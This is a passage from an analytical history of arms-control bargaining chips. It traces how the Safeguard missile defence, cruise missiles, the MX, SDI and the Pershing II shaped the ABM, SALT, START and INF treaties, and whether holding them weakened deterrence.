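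The result is easier to apply to conventional forces than to large nuclear powers. It depends on an armed state expecting more from a war against a weaker opponent than from half of the prize, and few governments would expect that if the opponent could retaliate against their cities. The arming in the model is also secret, so it cannot deter anyone, as Meirowitz and colleagues point out. A bargaining chip has to be visible, or the rival won't make concessions to have it removed. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspections that made arming easier to see would lead states to arm more or less.

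## Did American missile defences win the 1972 ABM Treaty?

The American missile-defence programme had changed purpose twice before Richard Nixon's administration offered to trade it. Early plans to protect the whole country against Soviet missiles proved too expensive, and the technology was too limited. In September 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced a thinner system, Sentinel, to protect American cities from a small Chinese attack. Nixon replaced it in March 1969 with Safeguard, a plan for 12 sites. The first two would guard fields of Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based missile, at Grand Forks in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana. According to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), other sites would eventually have defended cities and industry.

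Nixon wanted to build Safeguard, but he also wanted to bargain with it. The Soviet Union was adding long-range missiles quickly, and he hoped an American defence against them would give Moscow a reason to stop, as Cameron describes. He therefore wanted a limit on Soviet offensive missiles in return, and a treaty limiting only defences would not have been enough.

### One vote in the Senate

Baucom's *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1989) recounts that on 6 August 1969 the Senate first rejected, by 89 votes to 11, a proposal from Senator Margaret Chase Smith to cut all the money for Safeguard, including research. She then helped to write an amendment that would have stopped deployment but kept the research. The Senate split 50–50, and Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against the amendment. Under Senate rules it would have failed on a tie anyway, although people often credit Agnew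 with saving Safeguard. More importantly, anyone in Moscow could read in the newspapers that half the Senate opposed deployment.

In 1970 the administration asked for more sites and relied more heavily on the argument that it needed something to trade. This argument was awkward to make in public because Soviet leaders might decide to wait until Congress lost interest, and senators who had heard in 1969 that Safeguard was vital might ask why Nixon could now give it away. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, therefore briefed congressional leaders in private on 23 July. The New York Times and the Washington Post reported the meeting the next day.

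Some members of Congress thought that research alone would give the negotiators enough to trade. Others replied that the Soviet Union would not limit its own defences unless the United States was committed to deploying some. On 12 August the Senate voted 52–47 to keep $322 million for two new sites. Before the vote, the White House had sent undecided senators a message from Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, about Safeguard's importance to the talks. Baucom thinks it influenced two of them. If both had voted the other way, the administration would still have won 50–49.

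The bargaining argument kept Safeguard going, but the programme had little other support. According to *Special SALT Brief* (1972), a set of notes defending the eventual agreements, a four-site version tended to win support only as a bargaining chip, and Congress would not have paid for the full system under any circumstances.

### What Moscow accepted, and when

In June 1969, Nixon invited the Soviet Union to begin talks. Moscow did not propose a date until 20 October, after Safeguard had passed both houses of Congress, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki four weeks later. The Soviet delegates' eagerness to discuss missile defences surprised the Americans.

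In April 1970 the United States proposed that each side either ban missile defences or limit them to a single site around its capital. The capital-only limit was a strange offer. The Soviet Union was already building a system around Moscow, called Galosh, which could also protect about 300 Soviet missiles. The United States was building its own system, Safeguard, in Montana and North Dakota, and had no missiles near Washington to protect. Soviet negotiators quickly accepted the capital-only limit. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected them to refuse, which would have made it easier to ask Congress for more sites. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird worried that news of the Soviet acceptance would leak and weaken support for Safeguard in Congress.

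So Moscow had agreed in principle to strict limits on missile defences almost four months before the Senate's second vote. The harder question was whether it would limit offensive missiles too. In December 1970, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press), it formally proposed settling defences first and offensive weapons later. Nixon and Kissinger refused. In March 1971 Kissinger also turned down a compromise under which the two sides would negotiate the defensive agreement first but sign both together. He thought that once Congress knew a treaty on defences was ready, it would never vote more money for Safeguard, and the United States would have given up its chip for nothing.

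Holding the bargaining chip also made the defensive agreement harder to finish. *The Purposes of Arms Control* recounts that Laird and his deputy, David Packard, regretted the April 1970 offer when it appeared that the Senate might fund more sites at missile fields. In March 1971 the American delegation asked for four sites to the Soviet Union's one, and it later lowered its request to three and then two. Kissinger privately admitted in August 1971 that he had "no military rationale" for the missile sites. He wanted to keep asking for them because the administration had requested them from Congress and because the demand put pressure on Moscow. The Soviet negotiators held out for equal numbers and eventually got them.

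Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972. It allowed each country one site around its capital and one at a missile field, with 100 interceptors at each. It also banned nationwide defences and restricted the large radars that either side might have used to expand its system quickly. A separate five-year agreement froze land-based missile launchers at 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States, and capped submarine missiles.

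Neither country built its second site, and a protocol signed in 1974 reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept Moscow and the United States kept Grand Forks, which it soon closed because the site was not worth its cost. Woolf writes that Grand Forks operated briefly in 1974, while Baucom dates the closure to early 1976.

Moscow had already accepted the same limit of one site each in April 1970. Keeping Safeguard for another two years therefore did not win tighter limits on Soviet defences. If keeping it gained the United States anything more, it was the freeze on offensive missiles.

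### Reasons to think Safeguard mattered

At their 1967 summit with President Johnson, Soviet leaders refused to limit missile defences. Less than five years later they signed a treaty doing so. Cooper attributes part of this change to the American decisions to build missile defences and to put several warheads on each missile so that some would get through Soviet defences. The dates fit this explanation, although they fit Sentinel better than Safeguard, because Moscow had agreed by 1968 to hold talks, before Nixon took office.

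Soviet behaviour during the talks is better evidence. Moscow kept asking for an agreement on defences alone, and would hardly have done so if it thought Safeguard was harmless or that the Senate was sure to cancel it. Gerard Smith, who did not much like the system himself, believed his Soviet counterparts took it seriously. They worried mainly that it might grow into a nationwide defence that could block a Soviet retaliatory strike.

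Soviet testimony about 1972 is scarce, but a later episode supports the same conclusion. Nazarkin (2021), a former Soviet arms negotiator, writes that when Reagan's missile-defence programme put the treaty in doubt in the 1980s, Moscow offered to reduce its offensive forces if both countries promised not to withdraw from the treaty for 15 to 20 years, a period it later cut to ten. Soviet leaders were evidently willing by then to trade cuts in offensive forces for limits on American defences. This makes it easier to believe that they were willing to make concessions in 1972, though the American programme and the Soviet leader were different then.

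The clearest sign of an actual trade comes from the spring of 1972. The Soviet Union had resisted any limit on its submarine missiles. Washington indicated that if Moscow accepted one, the United States would move halfway towards the Soviet position on defensive sites. In April, Brezhnev accepted a limit and Kissinger accepted equal numbers of sites. The United States gained rather little from this apparent trade. According to Burr, the agreement allowed the Soviet Union the fleet of 62 missile submarines it had wanted in the first place.

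### Reasons for doubt

Woolf argues that Soviet leaders probably knew how little support Safeguard had and may have discounted it. She adds that they may have wanted limits anyway if they doubted that missile defences were affordable or would work. A CIA assessment from August 1970 supports her second point. It reported that the Soviet Union had greatly scaled back its plans to defend Moscow, probably because it recognised that an attacker could overwhelm the system or exhaust its interceptors. The United States began deploying multiple-warhead missiles that year, which would make both easier.

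These doubts explain why Moscow was willing to limit its own defences better than they explain why it worked hard to limit American ones. A government that has lost confidence in its own system may be more anxious to stop a richer rival from developing a better one. Laird and Packard believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a defence far better than anything the Soviet Union could build. If Soviet leaders suspected the same, their doubts about Galosh would have made Safeguard a better bargaining chip.

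After 1967 the Soviet Union was also catching up in long-range missiles, so a freeze no longer meant accepting permanent inferiority. Cameron cites the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that Moscow hoped to turn its growing power into diplomatic prestige, and equal treatment in a treaty with the United States was one way to do that. Moscow would have had both motives even if the Senate had cancelled Safeguard in 1969.

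Washington was also offering other inducements. Nixon and Kissinger had promised to speed up negotiations over Berlin, which Moscow was keen to finish, and there was talk of more trade. On 11 May 1971 Kissinger threatened to close his private channel to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and to conduct all further negotiations, including those on Berlin, in public. The next day, by Baucom's account, Dobrynin reported that the Soviet Union would negotiate offensive and defensive limits together and would stop insisting that each side have only one site, at its capital. Burr's documents suggest that Dobrynin was already moving towards joint negotiations, so the threat may have affected only the question of sites. Either way, the timing makes it hard to give Safeguard sole credit for the breakthrough that Nixon announced on 20 May.

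Scholars were arguing about the value of such chips within a few years. Bresler and Gray (1977) examined the practice in *The bargaining chip and SALT*, which Garthoff (1978) cites in *SALT I*, his own assessment of the talks. Garthoff had been the American delegation's executive secretary and took part in much of the detailed bargaining over the treaty. He thought the treaty had clearly reduced competition between the two countries, but warned that pursuing bargaining chips can get in the way of arms control and encourage more weapons building. He regarded the failure to limit multiple warheads as the main shortcoming of the talks.

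Soviet concern about American missile defences probably helped to produce the treaty and to bring offensive missiles into the bargain. It is much less clear that Congress had to pay for deployment to achieve this. Soviet negotiators worried most about the system that the United States might build later, and a strong research programme could have sustained that worry, as some senators argued in 1970. The Soviet records that might settle the question are mostly missing. Safeguard is also not a good guide to what happens when a state trades away a weapon it depends on, because the United States never depended on Safeguard.

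### Did holding Safeguard weaken deterrence?

Safeguard could strengthen deterrence only by saving some American missiles from a first strike, and it would not have saved many. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's staff reported an estimate that, against the worst Soviet threat expected by 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about 10 more Minuteman missiles than no defence. That was about 1% of the more than 1,000 American land-based missiles, and the United States could also retaliate with submarines and bombers. Offering to give up Safeguard therefore gave Soviet leaders no reason to think that American retaliation would be weaker or less likely.

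The trade probably helped deterrence, because the United States lost only the chance to protect a few silos, while the Soviet Union gave up the right to a nationwide defence. Closing Grand Forks made little further difference, since its 100 interceptors could not have done much against a large Soviet attack.

The risk to stability was that Safeguard might have expanded from defending silos to defending cities. Defending silos protects a country's ability to retaliate without weakening its rival's. But a city defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a rival had left after a first strike. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban on missile defences was probably not in America's interest, partly because it would make the Soviet Union better able to retaliate after an American first strike. Soviet planners could have reasoned the same way and concluded that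 their country needed more missiles.

Safeguard's bargaining value depended largely on Soviet fear that it would expand. The American negotiators believed that Moscow would never accept a treaty allowing four American sites and only one Soviet site. Nixon knew this, but he thought the proposal might still be useful because it would make Soviet leaders worry about expansion. Such fear can also lead a rival to build more weapons. The Soviet Union did start work on more missiles in 1971 than in all but one year of the previous decade. But its build-up had begun well before Nixon announced Safeguard, and there is no good evidence of how much Safeguard added to it.

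Safeguard also took money that could have gone to forces more likely to survive an attack. Its two original sites accounted for about $1 billion of the defence bill in 1970 alone. The United States had to give up the Malmstrom site under the treaty, and the Grand Forks site closed soon after it opened. Safeguard was very poor value as protection for American missiles, so the spending is hard to justify except by what it won from Moscow.

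## What became of weapons that were bought as chips and kept?

Critics of bargaining chips say that governments rarely trade them away as the United States traded Safeguard. More often, they say, a government buys a weapon to trade, the talks drag on, and by the time its rival makes an offer, the government no longer wants to give it up. The best example is the long-range cruise missile.

### Cruise missiles

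A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead to its target. In June 1972, within a month of the first SALT agreements, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird proposed a long-range nuclear version that submarines could fire. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, argues that Laird wanted to show Moscow that the United States would match its build-up, but that he had no convincing military reason for choosing this weapon. The proposal also had a bargaining purpose. The Soviet navy already had cruise missiles, Soviet negotiators had apparently refused to discuss them, and American officials saw little hope of changing that without a similar weapon.

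The armed services were unenthusiastic. Engel recounts in *The Politics of Naval Innovation* that a captain on the naval staff phoned the project's director, Walter Locke, that June and told him to spend the money on work the Navy could use afterwards, implying that the programme would last a year. Carrier admirals feared that the weapon would compete with their aircraft, the Air Force resisted a version for its bombers, and the Army refused to develop one for use on land.

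But the missile turned out to be very good. It fitted in a torpedo tube, flew more than 2,000 miles in tests, and could stay below 200 feet, with a radar reflection about the size of a seagull's. Huisken suggests that Soviet leaders at first took it for a bargaining chip and ignored it. By early 1975 they were deeply worried. Their worry made the missile more valuable in negotiations, but the Pentagon was becoming keener on it at about the same time, which made the United States less willing to trade it.

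In August 1975 the Soviet ambassador told Henry Kissinger that Moscow could not accept a treaty that left 11,000 American warheads on air-launched cruise missiles uncounted, according to *SALT II*, an official Defense Department history. Soviet leaders had hoped to cut military spending, but now faced paying for better air defences and a cruise missile of their own. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to keep the missiles for limited strikes, such as an attack on Murmansk if Soviet troops invaded Norway. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Kissinger's adviser Helmut Sonnenfeldt thought the Poseidon missiles already on American submarines could do that job.

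In January 1976 Kissinger came close to a deal in Moscow. The Soviet Union would allow air-launched missiles with a range of up to 2,500 km if each bomber carrying them counted as a multiple-warhead missile. It would also lower the ceiling on each side's long-range missiles and bombers from 2,400 to about 2,200. In return it wanted a 600 km limit on ship- and ground-launched missiles, and no limit on its new Backfire bomber.

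Admiral James Holloway, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed the deal at the White House. He writes in his memoir that the Navy saw the cruise missile as the main future weapon for its cruisers, destroyers and submarines. He warned President Gerald Ford that the chiefs would have to tell the Senate they disagreed, and Ford decided not to go ahead without their support. But the minutes quoted in the Defense Department history show Holloway telling an astonished Ford that the Navy had no programme for putting these missiles on surface ships and did not think much of the idea. The minutes are better evidence of what he said, because he wrote the memoir decades later, after the Navy had fired hundreds of Tomahawk cruise missiles in war. On either account, the Pentagon helped to block the deal before it had decided what the missile was for.

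The SALT II treaty of June 1979 did little to restrain the cruise missile. Each side could arm 120 bombers with long-range cruise missiles before it had to give up any multiple-warhead missiles to make room for more. At 20 missiles each, 120 existing B-52s could carry 2,400. Soviet negotiators thought they had agreed with Ford in 1974 to count every such missile separately. Under that rule, those 2,400 would have filled the entire American allowance. The treaty also limited the range of ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles to 600 km, but only until the end of 1981, two years before the first ground-launched missiles were due in Europe.

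The United States used the cruise missile as leverage without giving it up. Washington badly wanted a freeze on the number of warheads per ballistic missile, and Soviet negotiators would agree only if cruise missiles on bombers were limited. They eventually accepted the freeze in return for looser limits than they had asked for. The Senate never ratified the treaty, and in November 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded the treaty's limits by arming one more B-52 with cruise missiles.

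Keeping the air-launched missile probably strengthened deterrence. It took five to ten hours to reach its target, so it was poorly suited to a surprise attack but good for retaliation. Huisken cites an estimate that 45 surviving bombers carrying 900 of the missiles could destroy about 80% of Soviet industrial targets.

The effect on arms-race stability was worse. By February 1979 the Soviet Union was testing a longer-range air-launched missile, and American officials had hardly considered how to defend against such weapons. Arms Control Wonk (2010) quotes analysts who estimated in 1977 that the Soviet Union would have to spend $10–15 billion on better air defences. They counted this as an advantage because they expected the money to be taken from Soviet offensive forces.

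### The MX missile

The MX had a clearer military purpose. The Air Force wanted a missile that was accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos and hard for Soviet missiles to destroy first. President Jimmy Carter planned to move 200 of them among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, but the shelters were expensive and local people strongly opposed them. Reagan dropped the plan and asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, Ford's former national security adviser, to find an alternative.

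In April 1983 the commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos and developing a small single-warhead missile, later nicknamed Midgetman. It accepted that the silos were vulnerable but hoped the MX would help win cuts in the Soviet Union's heavy missiles, especially the ten-warhead SS-18.

A vulnerable missile with ten accurate warheads gives both sides reasons to fire early. Suppose that American radars report an attack during a crisis. Soviet missiles take about half an hour to arrive. By waiting to find out whether the warning is real, the president could lose 50 MX missiles and their 500 warheads, but firing at once would start a nuclear war if the alarm were false. The accuracy of the MX is another reason to fire quickly, because it can destroy Soviet missiles only while they are still in their silos. Soviet commanders also have reasons to attack first, since the MX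 threatens their own missiles, the Americans might launch it early, and a first strike could destroy it with relatively few warheads.

The danger was limited because American submarines could retaliate even if every silo was lost. Kissinger's staff had made this point about the older Minuteman missiles in the early 1970s, and even the Air Force thought people exaggerated the threat to them. A Soviet first strike would still have been close to suicidal. The MX mattered most in a crisis where leaders already believed war was coming and were choosing between bad options.

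Congress, uneasy about the silos, capped the deployment at 50 missiles in 1985. Woolf argues that the MX never really served as a bargaining chip, because there is no evidence that the Reagan administration planned to cancel it and START did not restrain it. In June 1983, Adelman asked for all the Soviet medium and heavy missiles in exchange for the MX. That would have gutted the Soviet land-based force, so it is hard to read as a serious offer.

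Cooper also considers the rail-mobile MX and the road-mobile Midgetman, which the United States was developing while it proposed limits on heavy and mobile missiles in START. He thinks the United States was telling Moscow to accept limits on weapons in which the Soviets led, or see the United States catch up. The United States cancelled both programmes after START, and Cooper concludes that the treaty had closed the gap they were meant to fill.

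The dates weaken his case. The two countries signed START in July 1991. President George H. W. Bush ended work on the rail-based MX and the mobile version of Midgetman that September, after a failed coup in Moscow, and cancelled the rest of Midgetman in January 1992. START allowed mobile missiles, so it did not require these cancellations. The programmes may have put pressure on Soviet negotiators during the talks, but their cancellation looks more like a response to the Soviet Union's collapse than a trade for a Soviet concession.

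### START and START II

| | START, signed 1991 | START II, signed 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads per side | 6,000, with up to 4,900 on ballistic missiles | 3,000 to 3,500 |
| Heavy missiles (SS-18) | Halved, to 1,540 warheads | Eliminated |
| MX in silos | Allowed within the overall limits | Eliminated |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Up to 1,100 warheads | Allowed with one warhead each |
| Defences against missiles | No limits | No limits |
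| What happened | In force from 1994 to 2009 | Never took effect |

Under START, Moscow agreed to give up half the warheads on its heavy missiles, and the United States kept all 50 of its MX missiles. Washington therefore got much of what it was supposed to get in exchange for the MX without giving the missile up.

One explanation is that American programmes frightened Moscow into the cut. Cooper has some support for this from Linton Brooks, the chief American negotiator, who told him that Brooks's Soviet counterpart had privately admitted economic worries added to the pressure. Woolf gives Gorbachev more of the credit and thinks the American programmes may even have slowed the talks, because negotiators spent much of the talks' last few years working out how to count the new weapons. The two explanations are compatible, because a leader who wanted to spend less on weapons had a good reason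 to stop the other side from building more.

START II came closer to the trade the Scowcroft Commission had described. It banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, which would have eliminated both the MX and the SS-18. By then the Pentagon had lost interest in the MX because it had found no acceptable way to make the missile mobile and no longer feared a Soviet first strike. But START II collapsed in 2002, and Russia kept its SS-18s and began developing a new heavy missile, the Sarmat, to replace them.

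### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983, Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He hoped it would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", partly by using weapons in space to shoot them down. It cost about $30 billion over its first decade. Some of Reagan's officials wanted to trade limits on SDI for cuts in Soviet missiles, but he never thought of it as a bargaining chip.

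Gorbachev made a large offer for limits on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative when the two met at Reykjavik in October 1986. He proposed halving both sides' long-range nuclear forces within five years, and by the end of the meeting they were discussing eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten. In return, he wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to confine tests of space-based defences to the laboratory. Reagan accepted the ten years but not the laboratory limit, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

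Nothing in the SDI programme was close to deployment, so confining it to the laboratory for ten years would probably have delayed it without ending it. If Reagan had seen SDI only as a bargaining chip, this would have been an extraordinarily good trade. But he believed that it would one day protect people from nuclear attack, and that a world without nuclear missiles would still need insurance against cheating.

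The refusal to limit SDI sacrificed less than it seemed to at the time. At Reykjavik the two sides had settled on limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers, and START contained the same figures five years later. In 1989 Moscow stopped making limits on SDI a condition for signing START, although it reserved the right to leave the treaty if Washington left the ABM Treaty. Reagan and his successor therefore kept SDI and still got the first half of Gorbachev's offer. Nobody knows whether the two governments could have carried out the second half.

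Cooper counts Soviet fear of SDI as part of the leverage that produced START. But Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, examined official Soviet documents in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) and found that Moscow took the programme seriously, but that it complicated arms control and was not decisive in moving the talks forward. Soviet planners soon saw that they did not need to match SDI and concentrated on weapons to counter it, including better missiles and anti-satellite systems. Podvig's evidence deserves more weight than an argument from timing because it shows what Soviet officials were planning. It also fits Moscow's decision to drop its demand in 1989. But it doesn't rule out an earlier effect on Gorbachev, who could hardly have known in 1986 how little SDI would produce.

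The United States never deployed SDI, so keeping it added little to deterrence. It did give the Soviet Union a reason to develop missiles that could get through a defence, and it put the ABM Treaty at risk. In the mid-1980s, according to the National Security Archive, government lawyers reinterpreted the treaty to allow the development of space-based defences. The administration loosened the treaty in this way instead of trading SDI for a stronger one. The Clinton administration restored the stricter reading, but President Trump's Golden Dome has revived the ambition behind SDI.

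### How a chip becomes permanent

Civilians at first did more than the armed services to keep the cruise missile, although people often blame the services for keeping weapons that governments meant to trade. William Clements, who became deputy defence secretary in 1973, was looking for programmes that would give the United States leverage, and he became one of the missile's strongest supporters. Some naval officers joined him because the nuclear version would pay most of the cost of developing the anti-ship missile they really wanted. As late as 1974 the nuclear version had no clear mission. Engel thinks this vagueness was useful because it kept the carrier admirals from seeing a threat. In 1977 the Pentagon protected the programme further by giving it a joint office with its own money, supervised by a senior civilian.

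Uncertainty about a new weapon also makes officials reluctant to trade it. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* record a discussion just before Kissinger's trip to Moscow in January 1976. Clements said that the current cruise missiles would be obsolete by 1985 and that nobody could foresee what would replace them. When Ford asked how many ships would carry them, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said they would know in five years. Kissinger predicted that without a treaty the Navy would put fewer than 50 on surface ships. He wanted to trade away a weapon he thought had little value, while the Pentagon wanted to keep it because it might become very valuable. The Pentagon was right about the missile's future, but that doesn't show that it was right to refuse the deal.

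Other plans then come to depend on the weapon. In 1977 Carter cancelled the B-1, a new bomber designed to fly through Soviet air defences, so the old B-52s would need cruise missiles they could launch from a distance. The Joint Chiefs asked for a range limit of 3,500 km instead of 2,500 km, and the final treaty set no range limit on air-launched missiles. A missile that officials could have traded away in 1974 had become part of the main American plan for retaliation by bomber.

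By 1980 two designs were competing for the air-launched missile contract, and the United States planned to build about 3,400 missiles. Orders of that size give companies and legislators a stake in a programme, as Hayes warned. Few people lobby as hard for a treaty, because its benefits are spread over everyone.

The need for ratification makes the problem worse, because an American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate and senators ask the Joint Chiefs for their opinion. This is why Holloway's warning carried so much weight with Ford. Presidents also reassure doubtful senators by buying more weapons, so an arms control treaty can help create the next weapon described as a bargaining chip. In late 1978 Carter asked for money to develop the MX fully, and Huisken thinks he did so partly to win over opponents of SALT II.

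A government finds it easiest to give up a weapon that its own supporters have stopped defending. But a rival that notices this can wait for the weapon to be retired and give up nothing in return. The United States retired its MX missiles even though START II had collapsed. When it removed the last of them in 2005, Russia still had its heavy missiles.

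## Did giving up its intermediate-range missiles weaken NATO's deterrent?

Unlike the MX, the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile were traded away, in the INF Treaty of 1987. This is the hardest Cold War test of whether bargaining chips undermine deterrence, because NATO had said it needed these missiles to deter an attack, regardless of what happened to the Soviet ones. Safeguard, by contrast, had protected very little.

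### Why NATO wanted the missiles

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. The Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies had stronger armies than NATO, so NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war. Many of NATO's nuclear weapons had short ranges and would have devastated West Germany. If NATO used them, the Soviet Union could fire SS-20s at Western European cities. An American president would then have to accept the attack or launch missiles from the United States, knowing that Soviet missiles could destroy American cities in return.

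European governments feared that the American president would make a choice that separated Europe's security from America's, which analysts called decoupling. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* (2020), a history based on government archives, quotes the West German diplomat Klaus Blech warning the Americans in October 1978 that in a nuclear war in Europe, NATO might run out of medium-range weapons first and have to decide whether to use long-range ones well before the Soviet Union had to. That winter Chancellor Helmut Schmidt told Henry Kissinger that he doubted the United States would use its long-range forces in a crisis if nobody solved this problem.

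American missiles that could hit Soviet territory from Europe would fill the gap in NATO's deterrent. Woolf points out that the gap would have existed even if the Soviet Union had never built the SS-20, because American cities would still have been vulnerable and NATO's weapons would still have had too short a range.

NATO (1979) announced a two-track decision on 12 December. The United States would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, each with one warhead, and would offer the Soviet Union equal limits on missiles of this type. NATO delayed the deployment until 1983 to leave time for talks. It also promised to withdraw 1,000 older American warheads and to fit the 572 new ones within the lower total.

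Ministers called the deployment "necessary to meet NATO's deterrence and defence needs", but said they would re-examine those needs in the light of any agreement. *The Demise of the INF Treaty* (Lunn and Williams, 2019) recalls that NATO was willing to "halt, modify or reverse" the deployment. Officials had been firmer in a confidential report that September, writing that the need for modernisation "stands on its own, independent from arms control". The public announcement left out or reworded some of the strategic reasoning.

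This left NATO with two explanations for the missiles. Either they were an answer to the SS-20, or they were needed to tie American forces to Europe's defence. A deal that removed both the missiles and the SS-20s would be excellent in the first case but would reopen the gap between American forces and Europe's defence in the second. No NATO government was prepared to rule out such a deal, because it would have been hard to tell voters that the missiles were needed even if the Soviet Union gave up its SS-20s.

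### From a freeze to zero

The table shows how the main proposals changed.

| When | Proposal | Soviet missiles left | American missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | American | A limited number | The same number |
| 1980 | Soviet | All the SS-20s already deployed | None |
| November 1981 | American (the "zero option") | None | None |
| By April 1987 | Compromise | 100 warheads, all in Asia | 100 warheads, none in Europe |
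| December 1987 | Treaty | None | None |

In the zero option, President Reagan offered to cancel a planned missile deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped missiles it already had. Moscow refused and proposed phased cuts in all medium-range nuclear weapons in and around Europe, including some American aircraft.

Soviet leaders also hoped to stop the deployment without giving anything up in return. They ran a propaganda campaign in Western Europe, where large crowds were protesting against the missiles. According to Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, Soviet officials had assured their Warsaw Pact allies that the missiles would never come. Concessions therefore looked unnecessary, just as state B in the earlier example gives up nothing for a weapon it expects A to cancel.

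The missiles began to arrive in November 1983, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on intermediate-range and long-range forces. In January 1985 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and Secretary of State George Shultz agreed to start new talks on intermediate-range missiles, long-range forces and space weapons. Real progress began in 1986. Gorbachev first offered to remove the missiles from Europe and keep some in Asia, then to give up shorter-range missiles as well, and finally to accept a worldwide ban. He and Reagan signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States 846, and inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and factories.

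Some of the Americans involved had never expected Moscow to agree to ban intermediate-range missiles. Cooper interviewed officials who still believe that Richard Perle, a hawkish Pentagon official, proposed a worldwide ban to wreck the talks. Two others recalled that the ban was made worldwide because Japan had objected to one covering only Europe, which would have let the Soviet Union move its SS-20s to Asia.

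### Deployment or Gorbachev?

Gorbachev's rise to power does not explain the Soviet return to the talks, because Gromyko and Shultz had agreed to the three-part negotiations two months before he took office. A former member of the American delegation, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2012), mistakenly credited Gorbachev with starting them.

Cooper's interviewees thought the deployment had brought Moscow back to the talks. Elaine Bunn, who worked on the negotiations, said the Soviets had not expected NATO to deploy the missiles and became serious once it did. People tend to think well of policies they worked on, but Moscow had assured its Warsaw Pact allies that NATO would not go through with the deployment, which supports her account.

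Woolf replies that the Soviet Union's first reaction to the missiles was to walk out of the talks, so the missiles alone could not have produced a treaty. The walkout is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was also a way to frighten Western voters into stopping the rest of the deployment, and it became pointless as more missiles arrived. The January agreement also covered space weapons, which is a better reason for caution about crediting the missiles. Moscow badly wanted to restrain Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative and might have come back for that reason even without Pershing IIs in Germany.

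Gorbachev had much more to do with what happened next. The American position in 1987 was close to the one Reagan had announced in 1981, so agreement became possible because the Soviet position changed. Gorbachev's predecessors had faced the same missiles and never offered to scrap every SS-20. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and improve relations with the West, and he accepted a treaty under which his country gave up far more than the United States did.

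The deployment gave Washington something to trade and ended Soviet hopes of getting the American missiles removed without making concessions. Gorbachev decided how much the Soviet Union would give up in return. A more cautious Soviet leader might have settled for equal numbers on each side, as NATO had asked in 1979.

### Ten minutes' warning

NATO held these missiles for about four years before agreeing to give them up. In that time, the Pershing II made a crisis more dangerous because it could reach its target in about ten minutes, compared with half an hour for a missile fired from the United States. Yurii Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, called the new weapons a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple".

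A force of 108 warheads could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, which had more than a thousand land-based missiles as well as submarines. But it might have destroyed command centres before anyone there could order retaliation. A government that fears this can let junior commanders fire on their own authority, or it can plan to fire on warning, which carries the same risk of a false alarm as with the MX. The cruise missiles added little to this danger because they were slow.

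CIA analysts reached a similar conclusion in a study published by the National Security Archive (2025). Soviet doctrine already strongly favoured striking first if nuclear war seemed certain. The analysts thought the Pershing II gave Soviet commanders another reason to strike first once they believed NATO was about to use nuclear weapons.

Many writers say this nearly happened during Able Archer 83, an exercise held from 2 to 11 November 1983 in which NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations were already very bad. Soviet aircraft had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board in September, and the United States had invaded Grenada in October. Leonard Perroots, an American general who later ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, reported that a Soviet air army had gone on alert during the exercise and made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear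 weapons". In 1990 a presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence, conducted more than 75 interviews and concluded that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets.

Miles disagrees, based on Soviet, East German and Czechoslovak records. Warsaw Pact intelligence officers knew the exercise's script in advance and had watched similar exercises in earlier years. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. RYaN, the Soviet project for detecting a surprise attack, was still at the research stage, although accounts of the scare often describe it as the source of the alarm. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, spent its first meeting after the exercise on domestic business.

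The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An air force in East Germany can go on alert without anyone in the Politburo expecting war, and even the CIA officers who answered Perroots accepted that Soviet aircraft there had been at abnormally high readiness. The evidence for a local alert is much stronger than the evidence that Soviet leaders were about to attack. A local alert would still have been dangerous, because American commanders could have responded with one of their own. The advisory board praised Perroots for not escalating.

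Able Archer is poor evidence about the Pershing II, because the first of these missiles reached West Germany after the exercise ended. A calm Soviet reaction to a familiar exercise also does not prove that Soviet leaders would have stayed calm in a real crisis. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, suggests that a false alarm that September is a better test. A Soviet satellite system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a mistake. An officer with ten minutes' warning of a Pershing attack would have had much less time to make that judgement.

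Torigian also notes that Reagan believed there had been a war scare, and that this was one reason he sought a steadier relationship with Moscow. The tension of 1983 may therefore have made both the United States and the Soviet Union more eager for a deal.

### The objections of 1987

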